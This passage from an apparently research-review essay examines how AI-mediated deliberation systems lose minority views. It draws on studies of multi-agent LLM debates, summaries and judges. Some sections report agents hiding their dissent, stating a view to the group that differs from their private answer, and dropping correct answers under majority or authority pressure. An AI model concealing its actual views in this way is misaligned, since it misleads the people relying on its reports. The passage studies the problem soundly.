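They are small, however, and not all are unfair. One of the unusual opinions was about using AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary for policymakers can safely leave out. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would also represent rare views less fully. The scoring model is also imprecise, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own judgements. The study is good evidence that the summaries consistently favour common views, but it doesn't show how often a summary omits something that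 would change a decision.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, cites research that found AI summaries neglect minorities and depend on the order in which the model reads the opinions. The evidence for the order effect is doubtful. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but its own test found no meaningful effect.

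Detail can also disappear before anyone summarises it, because people have started using language models to write their comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US regulations and asked models to comment on proposals. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched those that people had made. The models criticised proposals broadly but gave fewer specifics, citations and personal experiences. Most models agreed with government commenters more often than with any other group, and with labor unions least often. Giving them personas didn't remove this tilt. If the wheelchair user asks a model to write her comment and doesn't mention the $300 herself, that detail may never reach the mediator.

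## Which designs keep disagreement visible?

The wheelchair user's $300 can drop out of an answer when a designer chooses the participants, decides what they read first, tells them what to write, picks a result, or publishes it. Evidence about people suggests a safeguard for each stage, and researchers have tried some of them with AI agents, mostly on questions that have right answers.

### Choosing who takes part

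Giving agents different personas may not produce enough variety if one model plays them all. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Ariel Sela tests whether giving each perspective a different model helps.

In Sela's system, the AI Council, three agents each argue for a different policy, criticise the other two and answer the criticism. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the policies. Each judges by an assigned value, such as security, simplicity or performance, and never sees the others' rankings. In some runs one small model, Mistral 7B, filled every role, and in others seven different small models shared the roles.

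Sela ran 60 deliberations on how child welfare services should balance family preservation with child safety, and 60 on how cities should make housing affordable. The table shows how concentrated the seven evaluators' first choices were on one policy. The measure ranges from 14.3%, when they split 3–2–2, to 100%, when they all choose the same policy.

| Question | One model | Seven models | Seven models, votes weighted by coherence |
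|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

Using seven models instead of one cut the leading policy's average support from about 5.6 to 4.5 votes out of seven on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. On child welfare, intensive family support, which offered families the most resources, won all 25 single-model runs and still won 32 of the 35 mixed ones. On housing, the single model chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs, while the mixed groups chose rent control 15 times, public housing 12 times and deregulation 3 times, with 5 ties. A city that ran the mixed version only once could easily mistake one of these results for the council's settled view.

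Some of the extra disagreement probably came from the models rather than the values. Three evaluators shared the value of security, but on child welfare one consistently voted for established methods while another often drifted into arguing about performance. Sela also used only one model for the single-model runs, and a different model might have spread its votes more widely. The same doubt applies to the mixed groups in DelibTrace.

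The last column of the table shows Sela's attempt to correct for drift. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasoning without seeing its ranking and scored from 0 to 1 how well the reasoning followed from the assigned value. Each evaluator's votes then counted in proportion to its score. On child welfare this helped the dissenters, because several evaluators who backed the favourite had reasoned poorly. On housing it hurt them, because the two highest-scoring perspectives usually favoured deregulation. The weighting changed the overall winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs, so checking the quality of reasoning can also determine the winner. Sela sensibly recommends publishing the weighted and unweighted results together.

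*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a software library for building simulated discussions, leaves more of these choices to the user. A user can draw personas at random from a national survey of Americans, decide which agents read which others, and add a moderator to summarise. An agent has more influence if more of the others read it. The library also offers instructions based on two schools of democratic theory. The older school seeks universal consensus by exchanging reasons, while the newer one values personal testimony and accepts that people may still disagree after a perfect discussion.

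Personas with full demographic details produced more varied answers than the prompt "You are a liberal" in at least 95% of comparisons. In three experiments, simulated focus groups of liberals or conservatives helped write proposals on solar panels, charter schools and a homeless shelter. Real people with the same leaning preferred these proposals to a single model's in 66–88% of trials. This is good evidence that simulated groups can help tailor a message to one side. None of the library's six case studies tested whether a minority's point survives a discussion.

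AI can also speak for people who are missing from a human discussion. Fulay and Roy (*The Empty Chair*, 2025) tried this at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability with 19 students, most of them already committed to the cause. Their tool transcribed each small group's conversation, invented three people the decisions might affect, such as a local shop owner, and wrote what each would dispute or find missing.

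The students agreed strongly that the tool sparked discussion of missing perspectives. Two groups adopted versions of its questions about the cost to small businesses, but most of its questions did not reach the expert panel, and some students found them too general. This may be partly because the tool's instructions told the model to "keep the questions relatively general". One student feared that such tools could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy had no comparison group and did not ask real shop owners whether the invented one represented their views. The tool can prompt a group to ask who is absent, but what it says on behalf of those people is a guess until someone checks with them.

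### What participants see first

Private answers reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. The equivalent for AI agents is to store each agent's answer before it reads the others' answers. This takes almost no extra work, because most debate schemes already begin with separate answers.

The stored answers are useful because early disagreement can be a sign that the majority is wrong. Across all 600 programs in Shu's experiment, the judges' first majority was right 65.3% of the time when they split four to three, and 85.5% of the time otherwise. Discussion then removed most of the splits. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents at first disagreed, and after three rounds the agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. The system has to store the answers before the judges reconsider at all, since Shu found that judges who reconsidered alone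 also lost most of their disagreement.

Keeping agents apart for the whole process protects disagreement even better. Sela adopted this after three designs failed. When the small evaluators read one another's criticisms, they switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised. Even one relevant counterargument made their choices unstable. When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten trial runs. Larger models may weigh criticism better, but isolated agents of any size can't correct one another's mistakes or pool what they know.

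### What agents have to write

Groups that must agree tend to converge, which is one reason deliberative polls don't ask for a joint decision. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* how the wording of instructions can have a similar effect on AI agents.

In their mathematical model, an agent that sees a majority against it either hides its view, with probability c, or states it. An agent that hides its view adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Agents that speak openly and see dissent reconsider, which shifts them towards the right answer at a net rate γ. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer gain ground only if

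c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6. The correct minority then grows by 5% a round if agents hide half their dissent, and shrinks by 5% a round if they hide 70%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated rates of hidden dissent by comparing what agents told the group with what they answered when asked privately. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. On three of the four sets of tasks, groups gained less from discussion the further their hidden dissent rose above the threshold.

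Requiring agents to always state their views helped only one of four models gain more from discussion. Models that reason before answering hid less dissent, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. γ can't be used on the question of basic income, which has no correct side, but a designer could still compare agents' public and private answers.

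Telling agents to disagree doesn't preserve facts, as the stubborn agents in DelibTrace showed. Some facts never come up at all. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared people and AI agents on a card puzzle and found that when only one person chose a card, it almost always came up early in the discussion, but agents often didn't mention such a card at all. Making every agent state its facts at the start, as Li and colleagues did, addresses this problem.

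Wang and Yang also tried making agents state the grounds for every claim. This stopped agents from adopting an answer without giving any reasoning, but it also reduced disagreement. Ordinary debate left 14.2% of medical questions without a majority answer, compared with 0.4% under the new rule. Designers who want to keep both reasons and disagreements have to protect each separately.

### When a minority should overrule a majority

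If a system must return one answer, it could let a well-argued minority win. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The agents ended split two to one on 686 of these, and the lone agent was right in 175 cases, about a quarter. The majority was right on 74.5% of the split questions and 74.3% of all questions, so unanimous answers were no more reliable than split ones.

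The researchers then had GPT-4o read each split debate and decide whether to overrule the majority. It did so rightly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which made the system worse than a plain vote. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but another, simpler one seems to be that the lone agents were usually wrong. GPT-4o sided with 40% of the 175 that were right and only 18% of the 511 that were wrong, so it could tell them apart to some extent, but it still sided with more wrong agents than right ones.

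A judge in this position needs to be very reluctant to overrule the majority. Minority Sentinel uses a small statistical program that learns from 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent held its position, whether it brought new arguments and how often others endorsed its reasoning. The program overrules the majority only when the estimated probability that the minority is right passes a high threshold. It was right to overrule 39 times and wrong 9 times, and it raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

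The gain is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six tests using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all the tests, the best gain was 1.1 points. They also did not test a GPT-4o judge with an equally strict threshold, so the experiment doesn't rule out using a language model for the job.

The program learns from debates with known right answers, so it can't be trained on questions like whether a town should adopt a basic income. Its features might still help there. A lone agent that holds firm and keeps adding new facts could trigger a review by a person without overruling anyone, though this use is untested. Returning several statements, as generative social choice does, avoids the need to pick a winner.

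### Publishing the split

The French and Oregon examples show that an official text can include a minority's reasons. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied a separate question, how people respond when AI systems disagree. Their 348 participants predicted things such as a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and answered again.

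When the advisers agreed strongly, people relied on them too much. A single dissent reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. They did not deliberate, but the result still suggests that a council should publish a few distinct positions with their reasons rather than six separate essays.

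An interface can also show what remains unsettled. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) presents one in which a person discusses a topic with several models while a side panel lists points of agreement, open questions and the main arguments. All 12 people who tried it said it helped them consider multiple perspectives, but the study had no comparison with an ordinary chatbot.

Publishing the number of agents on each side can mislead readers. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) advises against presenting the number of agents that state a fact as evidence for it when their sources are not independent. Similarly, if four of six agents support the plan, readers can't infer how many residents do, because the designer chose the six agents.

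### A protocol that combines these parts

To combine the more promising of these designs, a council should base the personas on real residents' stated views rather than views inferred by the model.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. People whom the plan affects check a list of facts and mark those the answer must contain. | Inference. Wan and colleagues used such lists to measure losses, not to prevent them. |
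| 2. Each agent answers alone, and the system stores the answer. | Tested on questions with right answers, where early splits flagged mistakes. |
| 3. The agents discuss for one round with the list in every prompt. They give a ground for each claim and need not agree. | Partly tested. Honesty instructions and required grounds helped on factual tasks. Supplying the list again is inference. |
| 4. Each agent answers again in private. | Tested as a way to detect hidden dissent, not as a way to protect it. |
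| 5. A model drafts the report, and a checker returns it if a marked fact is missing. | Inference. |
| 6. The council publishes the split before and after discussion, with each minority's reasons and conditions. | Human assemblies have published minority reasons. With AI advice, researchers have tested readers' reactions to a split, but not this format. |

For the basic income plan, the marked facts would include the $600 payment, the loss of the $900 supplement and the wheelchair user's willingness to support the plan if the supplement stays. If her agent changed sides, the published report would show the change and still include her $300 loss.

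With six agents, the protocol takes 18 replies, plus drafting and checking, while a simple vote takes six. The larger burden is on the people who spend time checking the facts. Whoever marks the facts also gains power over the answer, much as Mary Laffoy gained power over the outcome in Ireland by controlling the ballot wording. No one has tested the six steps together.

### False balance and invented disagreement

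A system built to preserve disagreement can preserve too much of it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one side, and attributes it to treating facts as opinions. If one of the town's agents claimed that the wheelchair user would gain from the plan, reporting that "views differ" would be false balance, because $600 is less than $900.

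Single models don't always move towards false balance when users push them. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of the three models did so when users expressed scepticism about science, and one asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly. But those models weren't instructed to represent both sides, as deliberation systems often are.

Agents can invent disagreement by raising objections that no affected person holds. An agent told to object will find something to object to, and a model's guess at who disagrees can be wrong. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) asked models to reproduce how real people had differed over whether texts were offensive, and the models struggled. Challenging an agreement can also create dissent. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) warns that models abandon any answer once an authority questions it. Its method instead searches for evidence against the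 unanimous answer and tells the agents to change their answer only if that evidence warrants it.

Three checks, applied in order, could separate real dissent from both of these problems:

1. **Could evidence settle the dispute?** If so, the system should look for the evidence and publish the finding, not two sides. This catches false balance.
2. **Does the objection depend on its stated reason?** The designer runs the agent again with that reason removed. An agent that opposes the plan because the supplement would end should stop opposing it when the supplement stays. If it objects anyway, it is probably just playing a part.
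3. **Does anyone hold the view?** The council shows the objection to the people it concerns, mixed with others and without saying which came from AI, and asks whether any of them would make it.

These checks are a proposal. The second is easy to pass if the designer has written the condition into the persona, so the third is the most important. But the third can miss rare views. If one resident in twenty holds a view, a random sample of twenty residents has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it. An objection that nobody confirms should therefore stay in the report, labelled as raised by an AI system and not yet endorsed by any resident.
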